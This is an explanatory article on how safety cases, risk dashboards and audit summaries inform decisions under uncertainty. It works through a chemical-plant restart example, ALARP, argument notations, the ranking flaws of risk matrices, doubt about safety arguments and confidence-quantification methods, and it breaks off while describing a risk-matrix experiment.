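# How safety cases, risk dashboards and audit summaries inform decisions under uncertainty

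## What the documents are and what a decision-maker needs from them

Safety cases, risk dashboards and audit summaries are documents that organisations write about dangerous activities, in part to help somebody decide whether to start, continue, change or stop them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. A risk dashboard is a short, regularly updated display of indicators or ratings that lets managers see the state of many risks at once. An audit checks an organisation against stated requirements, and an audit summary condenses the findings for people who will not read the full audit. Nuclear operators, oil companies, railways, armed forces and hospitals use some or all of these documents. More recently, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have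 also started using them.

### A restart decision

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant must decide tonight whether to restart a unit that heats a flammable solvent under pressure. The unit has stood idle for four days while a crew cut out a corroded length of pipe and welded in a new one. The new pipe held in a pressure test. A contractor X-rayed the welds, but the film for one of them will not arrive until morning, ten hours from now. Each idle hour costs the company £6,000.

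The manager has three documents. The safety case, a couple of hundred pages long, gives the reasons why the unit is safe to run and the conditions those reasons depend on: the pressure must stay below 20 bar, the automatic trip must be able to cut off the feed, and the pipe walls must keep a minimum thickness. The manager can use it to check whether those conditions still hold after the repair. It was finished before anyone knew about the corrosion, so it contains nothing about the missing film.

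The dashboard is one page for the whole site, with fourteen green tiles and two amber ones. "Overdue maintenance" is amber and worse than the month before. The tile for this unit is green because the unit had not leaked when somebody compiled the page three weeks ago.

In the spring audit, the auditors sampled twenty repair jobs and found three in which a supervisor had signed off the work before the last test result came in. Their summary graded the finding "minor". It is more relevant to tonight's decision than anything on the dashboard, because the plant evidently has a habit of signing off work early, as the manager is now tempted to do. However, the finding provides no information about the pipe itself.

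The manager needs an estimate of how likely the weld is to fail and what would follow, some idea of how far to trust that estimate, and a sense of what the film could change and what waiting for it would cost. Suppose that 2 in 100 welds of this kind have a serious crack, and that a cracked weld would fail after restart and do £10 million of damage. Going ahead then carries an expected loss of £200,000, against £60,000 for waiting ten hours at £6,000 an hour, so the manager should wait. If only 2 in 1,000 such welds have a crack, the expected loss from going ahead drops to £20,000 and restarting is the cheaper option, though the people who work near the pipe may weigh the risk differently. Somebody might find the crack rate in the safety case's appendices, but the hourly cost of waiting doesn't belong in any of the three documents.

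### The usual parts of each document

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, gives a full recent account of what belongs in a safety case in *Safety cases*, a guide for its own inspectors. The "case" is typically a set of documents. An overall report describes the plant, its main hazards (conditions that could lead to harm, such as a fuel leak near a hot pipe), the measures against them, and the residual risk (the risk that remains with those measures in place). Analyses, test results and training records support the report. The case also provides operating limits, maintenance requirements and emergency plans for people on shift. ONR expects the overall report to make sense on its own, and says its readers include supervisors and managers who need accurate information for their decisions. It also expects the writers to point out where the case is optimistic,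 uncertain or weak, and how the operator is dealing with open safety issues.

ONR regards the operator as the owner and main user of the safety case, but practice has evidently drifted from that. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the new guidance aims to help operators return their safety cases to practical use, in place of documents that exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. The drift is easy to understand, because a safety case often has two decision-makers, the manager with the repaired pipe and a regulator. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* describes how the regulator reads the case and either grants a licence or asks for more analysis or more protection. A document that gets an operator through licensing may be of little help to the manager.

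Dashboards draw on a risk register, a list of known risks with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each. The ratings often come from a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood band and impact band, usually with coloured cells. In the plant's register, "release of hot solvent from pipework" might be in likelihood band 2 of 5 ("unlikely") and impact band 5 ("several deaths"). The cell for that combination is amber, and the dashboard shows only the colour. The bands are in the register, and the reasoning for them is in the safety case, if anyone wrote it down. Formal analysis has described other faults of risk matrices in detail.

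A good dashboard gives more detail about each risk than a colour rating. The UK Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021), a manual on risk reporting for civil servants, called for reports and dashboards to show how each main risk compared with its indicators, whether it was within the level of risk the board had agreed to accept, how well the countermeasures were working, and which way the risk was moving. It also called for reports to state clearly when an analysis rested on limited, partial or unverified data. The government has since deleted the guide as out of date, according to the update log of its *Orange Book* web page. The parent document, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, still requires departments to have timely, accurate and useful risk reporting that improves decisions.

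An audit summary normally covers what the auditors examined, which requirements they checked it against, what they found, how serious each finding is, and who must fix it by when. The nuclear industry has a similar document, the periodic safety review, which ONR expects at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap. The operator sorts the findings into strengths, where the control of risk matches good practice, and shortfalls, where it does not, then combines the separate reviews in an overview report with a judgement on whether the plant can run safely until the next review. Both documents compare a plant with a standard, but a periodic review also covers whether the standard has changed and what condition the equipment is in, so it can identify physical defects, such as a cracked pipe, that an ordinary audit of procedures can miss.

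### A small safety case, step by step

A safety case for the restart begins with a top claim that is specific enough to be wrong. The writers then break the claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a test or a record to support it:

- **Top claim:** the unit is safe enough to restart tonight and run at up to 20 bar until the October shutdown.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** the new pipe will hold the solvent. *Evidence:* the record of the pressure test at 30 bar; X-ray films of the welds (one missing).
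  - **Sub-claim 2:** if the pressure rises above 20 bar, the trip cuts the feed before the pipe reaches its limit. *Evidence:* last week's test of the trip.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** if solvent does escape, the operators can isolate the unit within two minutes. *Evidence:* records of drills and of gas-detector checks.

The argument is the reasoning from the three sub-claims to the top one. Here, it is roughly that solvent harms people only if it gets out, and it gets out only if the pipe is weak or the pressure is too high. Sub-claims 1 and 2 address those two causes, and sub-claim 3 addresses how the damage is limited if solvent gets out anyway.

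The safety case also rests on assumptions, which are statements the writers rely on without proving them. One is that the new steel resists this solvent as well as the old steel did. Nearly every safety case also depends on the assumption, whether or not it is written down, that the team has thought of every credible hazard. The last part is the residual risk. For this unit, the analysts might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion per year if all the measures work as described.

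Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, mostly in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold the reasoning ("strategies"), circles hold references to evidence ("solutions"), and ovals marked A hold assumptions. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones "in the context of". A hollow diamond under a claim means that part of the argument has not been developed yet. The reference work for the notation is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. Its example of an assumption is that all credible hazards have been identified. The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

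The other notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) finds that the two look much alike apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. (An assurance case is a safety case widened to cover other properties, such as security.) They differ more in emphasis. CAE users write out at length why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram's structure. In GSN, joining three sub-claims to a top claim with lines amounts to claiming that the three together are enough to support it. That claim can be false even when all three sub-claims are true, and a manager can easily miss it because it appears only as lines.

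### How low is low enough

Under British law, the standard for "safe enough" in the top claim is that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk averted. This test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment.

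In *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its staff two extreme examples of weighing a measure's cost against its safety benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most decisions don't require this weighing, because inspectors compare the plant with recognised good practice instead. It becomes necessary when good practice doesn't cover the case, as with new technology.

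ALARP can require a safety measure that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose the explosion, at 1 in 10,000 per year, would kill ten people, and a second trip valve would halve that chance. Over twenty years the valve would prevent 0.00005 × 10 × 20 = 0.01 deaths on average. At an assumed £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £20,000. The valve costs £40,000, so it fails the ordinary test. Under ALARP the operator must fit it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and twice the benefit may well not be. HSE gives no formula for what counts as gross, only the principle that the threshold can rise with the size of the risk.

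HSE also stresses that an accident can still happen when the risk is ALARP. A manager who reads "ALARP demonstrated" on a summary page therefore does not know how large the remaining risk is or how good the demonstration was.

### Where safety cases came from

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. British nuclear engineers adopted them for reactor design after the Windscale fire of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. Early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Their use spread as the philosophy of regulation changed. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. An operator who can choose the method has to justify that choice, and does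 so in the safety case.

Accidents drove much of the spread of safety cases. After an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and dioxin was released at Seveso in Italy in 1976, the European Community required dangerous plants to produce a safety report. Safety cases spread to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and to the railways after rail accidents in the same years. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found the history closely tied to high-profile accidents, though economic and technical change also contributed. In defence, safety cases became an essential part of buying equipment in 1996. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration began to recommend them for infusion pumps in 2010, after many reported incidents with the devices. Frontier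 AI companies are the most recent to adopt them.

Early safety cases did not include an explicit argument. In the late 1970s British engineers had to assess an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown relied on computers, and they had no good way to fit software into a narrative. Rushby recounts that they therefore required an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. For years people wrote these arguments as ordinary prose. When Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial safety cases in 1995, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, though it often turned out to be convincing. The notations GSN and CAE grew out of this difficulty.

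### Three kinds of uncertainty, and urgency

Some uncertainty is chance variation. If the unit leaks once every five years on average, the probability of three years without a leak is e^(−3/5), or about 55%. A clean three-year record is therefore more likely than not even if the unit has not improved, and a green tile based on that record reflects luck as much as engineering. Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) points out that in healthcare, too, relying on counts of errors and harm without knowing whether design or luck produced them may create a false sense of safety.

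Other uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The weld either already has a crack or does not, and the film will show which in the morning. Waiting can provide missing knowledge, but it does not reduce chance variation in tonight's run. A manager deciding whether to wait therefore needs to know which kind of uncertainty is involved, and an amber tile on a dashboard does not show that.

Finally, there is doubt about the argument itself. Suppose the missing film arrives early and shows a perfect weld. The pipe holds, the trip works, and the operators know their drill. But the repair crew has left a drain valve open, and on restart hot solvent runs onto the floor. The evidence was good and all three sub-claims were true, but the argument wrongly assumed that solvent could escape only because of a weak pipe or too much pressure.

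This third doubt is about confidence, meaning how sure one is entitled to be that a safety claim is true, as distinct from the level of risk the claim states. It can easily outweigh the stated risk. The analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 10,000 per year. If there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and the true figure in that case is 1 in 100, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000. A 1% doubt about the reasoning therefore roughly doubles the risk, and neither a matrix cell nor the phrase "ALARP demonstrated" can record that doubt.

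There is no agreed way to measure that doubt. Rushby explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the premises strongly suggest the conclusion without proving it, and logicians have no settled method for grading how strongly. He would like every reasoning step to be as conclusive as a proof, so that the only remaining doubt is about the evidence, which people can weigh, but he concedes that this may not be feasible in practice. He also recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", reasons why an argument might be wrong, much as engineers search a plant for hazards. The open drain valve is a defeater. But the search depends on someone wanting to find defeaters, and people who have spent months building a case tend to look for what confirms it.

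Urgency is how fast the cost of waiting grows, and it is separate from both the risk and the doubt about it. The idle unit costs a steady £6,000 an hour, which is tolerable for one night. If the solvent in the lines were going to set solid at four in the morning and wreck the pumps, the cost of waiting would jump at that point, but the risk from the weld and the doubt about it would be unchanged. Waiting for the film is cautious only because the unit is off. If the same doubt had come up while the unit was running, waiting would have meant running on a suspect weld all night.

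A risk matrix plots likelihood against impact, so it doesn't show how soon a risk could occur. The documents are also produced at intervals: the Government Finance Function wanted risk reports at least quarterly, and a nuclear safety review takes place about once a decade. A danger that develops in a day may need attention before the next report, so *The Orange Book* calls for agreed triggers that bring a significant issue to the board faster than the normal reports would. ONR goes further and says that if a review finds a major shortfall that compromises safety, the operator should act immediately, whether or not the review is finished.

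### Where a document can fail

Between a danger and a decision lie four steps, and a document can fail at any of them.

1. **Nobody finds the danger.** The team never thinks of the open drain valve. Whatever layout or rating scheme it uses, the document cannot contain what its writers do not know.
2. **Somebody finds it, but it does not get into the document.** The welder mentions that the steel looked odd, and the remark stays in the workshop. Or the safety case includes the missing film, and the summary that the manager reads leaves it out.
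3. **It is in the document, but the reader does not understand it.** The missing film appears in a footnote on page 140, or as an amber tile that the manager takes to mean "fine for now".
4. **The reader understands and does not act.** The manager knows about the film and restarts anyway because a customer is waiting, or else the person who understands the problem has no authority to stop the unit.

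A clearer diagram can help at the third step but not at the fourth, while more pages may help at the second and harm the third. Each of the first three steps can end in false assurance, a belief that a system is safe based on safety work that did not or could not reveal the danger. The Health Foundation, a British charity, warns that safety cases can become a paper exercise, remote from everyday practice, and that the wrong people may write them. People who never visit the unit are less likely to find the open valve, and a document that nobody uses cannot change what the manager does.

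No single type of evidence covers all four steps well. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost. They list practical obstacles to such research: few safety cases are public, companies cannot share data, and nobody will pay to run the same project twice, with and without a safety case. Formal analysis bears on the second step, because it can prove which information a rating or summary cannot convey. Controlled experiments bear on the third step, and on the fourth only to the extent that choices in an exercise resemble choices involving a real plant and customer. Studies of real documents and their users mostly cover the first two steps and offer a little evidence about the last. Accident inquiries can follow one danger through all four steps, although investigators already know that it ended in disaster. Outcome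 studies count accidents before and after a change in the law, so they measure the combined effect of all the steps but cannot attribute it to any one of them. Frontier AI companies publish some of their risk documents alongside their decisions to release a model, which provides evidence mainly about what gets written down and what the company then does.

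## Formal analysis: what a rating or summary leaves out

Arithmetic can reveal some faults in a document before anyone reads it. If two situations produce the same rating, a reader who sees only the rating can't tell them apart. This matters when the two situations call for different actions, so the analysis begins with how much a piece of information is worth to someone who has to act.

### What a warning is worth

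Suppose a plant has a 5% chance of being in a bad state, and running it in that state costs 200 (in thousands of pounds). Shutting it down costs 20 in either state. With no other information, running it has an expected cost of 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is less than 20, so the manager should run it.

The manager now also has a warning that appears in 80% of bad states and 10% of good ones. Over 1,000 occasions, it appears on 40 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. Shutting down at every warning costs 2,700 for 135 shutdowns at 20 each, plus 2,000 for the 10 bad states that came without a warning. The total is 4,700, or 4.7 per occasion, compared with 10 without the warning, so the warning is worth 5.3 per occasion. A perfect warning would reduce the cost to 1 per occasion.

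Shutting down is the better choice whenever the chance of a bad state is above 20/200, or 10%. A warning raises the chance from 5% to 40/135, about 29.6%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 10/865, about 1.2%. The warning has value because those two figures fall on opposite sides of 10%. The manager should shut down after a warning even though most warnings (95 out of 135) are false alarms. But if a shutdown cost 60, the threshold would be 30%, slightly above the chance of a bad state after a warning. The same warning would then have no value, because the manager should keep operating with or without it.

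If the result is then shown on a dashboard where amber covers any chance from 1% to 30%, the tile is amber with or without the warning. The manager's expected cost returns to 10, so the display is worth nothing even though it is accurate. A designer could avoid this by placing the edge of the band at 10%, but that requires knowing what a shutdown costs, and two readers of the same dashboard may face different costs.

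### Why risk matrices get the order wrong

A risk matrix uses bands like these for both likelihood and impact. In the smallest possible grid, each scale runs from 0 to 1 and is split at 0.5. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red, and the two mixed cells are amber. A risk with likelihood 0.49 and impact 0.49 is rated green, but its expected loss of 0.24 is nearly five times the 0.051 of an amber risk with likelihood 0.51 and impact 0.10.

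A cautious company may fear one large loss more than many small ones that add up to the same amount, so expected loss isn't the only sensible way to rank risks. A condition in *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) allows for this caution. It requires that if every risk-averse decision-maker would consider one loss riskier than another, the riskier loss must not get the better rating. The two-by-two grid breaks this condition too. The amber risk is barely more likely than the green one and costs about a fifth as much, so any risk-averse person would prefer the amber risk.

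The best-known analysis of such errors is risk analyst Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Cox also looked for colouring rules that would prevent a matrix's worst errors. He arrived at three conditions, which the project-management blog Eight to Late describes in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

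Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Risks of equal size (probability times impact) lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, whereas the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would cut through both cells, and some green risks above the curve would be larger than some red risks below it. So red and green cells cannot share an edge, and a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

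Betweenness requires that a small increase in both probability and impact not take a risk straight from green to red. No two-by-two grid can satisfy this. In the grid above, a risk that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on both scales crosses the corner where the cells meet and goes straight from green to red.

The idea behind consistent colouring is that equal risks should get the same colour. A grid of rectangles can't achieve this because curves of equal risk run through several cells, so Cox requires it only for the red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell, and the rule for green mirrors this.

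Together the three conditions almost fully determine the colouring. The left column and bottom row must be green, and nothing in the next column or row may be red. With three colours, a three-by-three matrix has only one permitted colouring: five green cells, three yellow, and one red in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells. Many real matrices don't meet the conditions. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, described a review of oil-industry papers that found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of them, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

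Cox's conditions guarantee only that red risks are larger than green ones, so even the permitted colouring can rank two risks wrongly when one of them is yellow. On a three-by-three grid with equal bands, a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.30 give a green risk of 0.29, while 0.35 on both scales gives a yellow risk of 0.12.

### When a matrix is worse than guessing

The errors increase when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which is common wherever people have already worked to prevent the severe ones. Suppose the probability and severity of each hazard on the two-by-two grid add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 is green, with an expected loss of 0.14. One with probability 0.15 and severity 0.60 is amber, with an expected loss of 0.09. Every hazard inside the green cell has an expected loss above 0.125, and every hazard inside an amber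 cell has one below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every green-amber pair in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

That example is built to be as bad as possible. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition under which Cox's argument applies. Yet every infection the matrix rated yellow posed a larger risk than every one it rated green. The team found reversals only after adding four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but of limited practical scope in this case. The test covered only twelve infections, none of which fell in the orange or red cells.

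The same data showed another fault more clearly, because the largest green risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. Some of this range comes from the scales, since engineers often make each band ten times as wide as the one below. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for military projects, points out that the risk within a single cell then varies by a factor of 100. For example, a cell might cover accidents that kill between one and ten people and have a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would then range from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year.

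Vague band labels add to the problem. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, observe that two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different weather warnings if the categories are not properly defined. A reader who sees only the final colour cannot tell whether two warnings differ because of the weather or because of the forecasters.

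### The defence of matrices

People who use matrices tend to answer that a matrix was never meant to decide anything. The security consultant Julian Talbot, in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), accepts Cox's list of limitations but argues that most of them cause harm only when people use a matrix in isolation. A matrix sorts a long list of risks so that a group can discuss the most important ones, and if a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Choosing what to do about the risks is a separate job, which needs information about costs and benefits that a matrix doesn't contain. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends the matrix as a coarse first sift, to be followed by closer analysis where needed. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices as a way to start a discussion.

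Sorting risks is rightly kept separate from choosing which ones to spend money on, as a simple example shows. Suppose a red risk has an expected loss of £1 million a year, and spending £900,000 would reduce it by £100,000. An amber risk has an expected loss of £200,000, and a £10,000 repair would remove it. The repair should be funded first, even though the amber risk has the lower rating. Cox's criticism that matrices can't guide spending applies to people who use them for that purpose.

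The defence is weaker on errors at the cut-off, because a sift also determines what a group does not discuss. In the two-by-two example, the meeting discusses the amber risk of 0.051 and leaves the green risk of 0.24 in the register. Discussing the agenda items skilfully can't correct that omission. How often this happens depends on how many large risks lie just inside a green cell, and the transfusion data suggest that there may sometimes be none.

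Risk matrices have a reputation as the tool of choice when there is little or no data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticizes them. An analyst who has real figures for probability and impact can easily multiply them and avoid the matrix's ranking errors. If the figures are guesses, the resulting ranking is also a guess, and multiplication has less of an advantage over a matrix. The analyst can at least show the uncertainty by drawing error bars on the matrix instead of a single point, as the Ministry of Defence suggests. The bars would show when a risk might belong in either of two cells.

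### Doubt about the argument

A safety case can avoid the crudeness of colours by putting a number on a risk. In the restart example, a 1% doubt about the argument roughly doubled that number, and the effect is far greater when the stated risk is tiny. Suppose a case claims that the probability of an accident is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is, the probability is 1%. The total is:

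0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000.

The doubt has raised the probability a hundredfold. Almost all of the total now comes from the second term, so further analysis of the same kind barely lowers it. If the engineers refine their claim to one in a billion but the 1% doubt remains, the total is still one in 10,000.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the general version of this calculation. In the paper's terms, a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe *given that its argument is sound*, but a decision-maker needs the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. The paper lists three ways an argument can fail: the background theory is inadequate, the model built from it leaves out something important, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists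 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, and they conclude that its safety report should not be the final word. They also examine the safety analysis for an earlier particle collider, at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that the Brookhaven machine would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists reported. Two researchers did find a flaw in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety,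 but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can lower the estimate of an ordinary risk as well as raise it, but a reported figure close to zero has almost no room to fall. They also consider the objection that no risk could ever be acceptable, since every argument might be flawed, and reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. In the example above, suppose another team reaches one in a million by a different route, also with a 1% chance of a flaw. The chance that both arguments are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk drops to about two in a million. Independent arguments are hard to find, though. If both teams relied on the same data, so that a flaw in one argument meant a 10%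 chance of a flaw in the other, the total would be about 11 in a million.

The hardest number to supply is the probability of an accident if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have little idea what it is, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1% in the example, the total is 1.1 in a million, close to what the safety case claimed. The calculation is more useful for showing when a tiny stated risk needs further support than for producing a replacement figure. Their evidence on how often arguments fail is also indirect. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that top journals do, but safety cases may fail more or less often.

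### Putting a number on confidence

Several research groups have tried to calculate confidence in a safety case's top claim from the structure of the case. An assessor scores each piece of evidence, and a formula uses the scores to calculate confidence in the sub-claims and then in the top claim. Some formulas use Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that feed into it. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it.

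In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve of these methods by reproducing the inventors' own examples and then altering them. For nine of the methods, they found a case that gave an implausible result. Two of the others had no example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the test.

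In one case, a system had 21 hazards, each with good evidence that the engineers had dealt with it, and the top claim scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that mostly counted against safety. The score fell only to 0.765, still acceptable under the method, because the 20 good results outweighed the bad one. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards with good evidence as a single hazard and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.079. A decision-maker could therefore get either score for the same system and evidence, depending on how the hazards were listed.

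Another method factored in confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When that confidence was 99.9%, the method gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe. When it was only 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a newer method and a reply. They assess the logic first and calculate confidence only if every step holds. A hazard with evidence against it would stop the assessment before the calculation. They also multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the conditions the step relies on, such as a complete hazard list. With 90% confidence in the sub-claims and 85% confidence that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%. With only 0.1% confidence in the list, the result is 0.09%,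 which is far more sensible than 86%.

Relabelling sub-claims can still raise their average confidence. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign should earn less confidence than the whole. They are right if assessors lower the scores accordingly, but the formula doesn't require them to. Multiplying the confidence scores has the opposite fault, because the result falls as the case gets more detailed. Twenty independent sub-claims at 99% each give only 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby once used multiplication and now keep it for special circumstances.

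Their reply does protect the calculation from the worst examples, but it leaves most of the assessment to the people who judge the logic, and the final number is only as good as their judgement. The calculation may also take a lot of effort. One of the methods that Graydon and Holloway tested needs nine probabilities for each step of reasoning, or 9,000 for an argument with 1,000 steps. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, treat such effort as a barrier to adoption and have built a model to estimate it in advance. Practitioners also doubt the numbers, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) extends that doubt to AI. For a manager, a plain list of the weakest points in the argument is probably more useful than a single percentage, because it also shows what to check.

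### Combining ratings

Dashboards often condense many ratings into one, usually by averaging them or by reporting the worst. If green scores 1, amber 2 and red 3, a site with nine green units and one red averages 1.2, and so does a site with eight green and two amber. The average therefore doesn't show that the first site has a red unit. Reporting the worst rating makes the first site red, but a site with ten red units would get the same rating, and would keep it until the staff had fixed all ten.

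We can calculate the loss from this using the warning from the start of this section. Suppose a site has ten separate units, each with its own 5% chance of a bad state and its own warning. A unit's tile is red if its warning appears and green otherwise. The manager can stop any unit at a cost of 20.

| What the manager sees | Best policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run all ten units | 100 |
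| Worst rating only | Run all ten units | 100 |
| Average rating | Stop the whole site if four or more units have warnings | About 98 |
| All ten ratings | Stop each unit that has a warning | 47 |

The worst rating is red 77% of the time, because ten units produce many false alarms. When it is red, any particular unit has only a 6.2% chance of being in a bad state, below the 10% needed to justify stopping it. The average shows how many units have warnings but not which ones, so it rarely justifies stopping any of them. A manager who sees only one of these summaries loses nearly all of the 53 that the ten warnings are worth. A manager who can click on the red tile and see the units behind it recovers that value, so a worst-case tile can work as a prompt to look further even though it is useless on its own.

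Many moderate risks can also add up to a large one without changing the overall rating. Ten independent amber risks with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of producing at least one accident, yet both the average and the worst rating are amber. The international standard on risk assessment, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists this as a limitation of matrices, since no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. The Ministry of Defence also warns against "accident splitting", in which an analyst lowers a rating by dividing one risk into several. If amber starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, an accident at that level can be described as two accidents at 1 in 2,000 each, which are both rated green although the total risk is the same.

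Graydon and Holloway found a similar loss in a method that summarised how often a system fails separately from how badly. They invented two systems with the same lists of failure frequencies and severities. The most frequent failure was the mildest in one system and the most severe in the other. The method gave both systems the same safety rating because it had dropped the information about which frequency went with which severity.

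Some of these faults have a remedy. Taggart and Wilke describe a warning matrix in which any outcome with a probability below 10% counts as "unlikely" and triggers no warning. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and produces no warning. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and produces a yellow warning. The forecast with the greater threat gets the lower rating because its 27% chance of at least moderate rain is split across three severity columns. They propose defining the columns as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", having the forecaster rate every column, and issuing the highest warning that results. More likely or more severe weather can then never lower the warning. They also allow a different matrix for each stage of a storm's approach, so the warning can show urgency, which ordinary matrices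 cannot do, by moving from yellow to red as the storm gets closer.

None of these results were tested on readers. They prove that a format can mislead and, in extreme cases, must mislead anyone who relies on it alone. But a manager may know which green risk is nearly amber, or call the control room before trusting a dashboard tile. Cox noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Finding out what readers take from them requires experiments with people.

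## Controlled experiments: how format changes understanding and choice

In a randomised experiment on format, researchers present the same facts in different ways and randomly assign each person to one version. With enough people, the groups start out much alike, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the format. These experiments can show whether readers understand a display, and in some, researchers also ask readers what they would do in response.

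### Labels on a risk matrix

The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the main threats to the country, places each risk on a matrix with five likelihood bands. Each band covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below it, but the 2017 edition numbered its scales in equal steps. A flood moves down one band whether its chance falls from 25% to 5%, a drop of 20 percentage points, or from 1% to 0.2%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points.

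In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers grasp this and whether a better design would help. Their first online experiment had 1,426 participants, who matched the British population in age and sex. Each saw one of four formats: an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. All four described imaginary floods, A and B.

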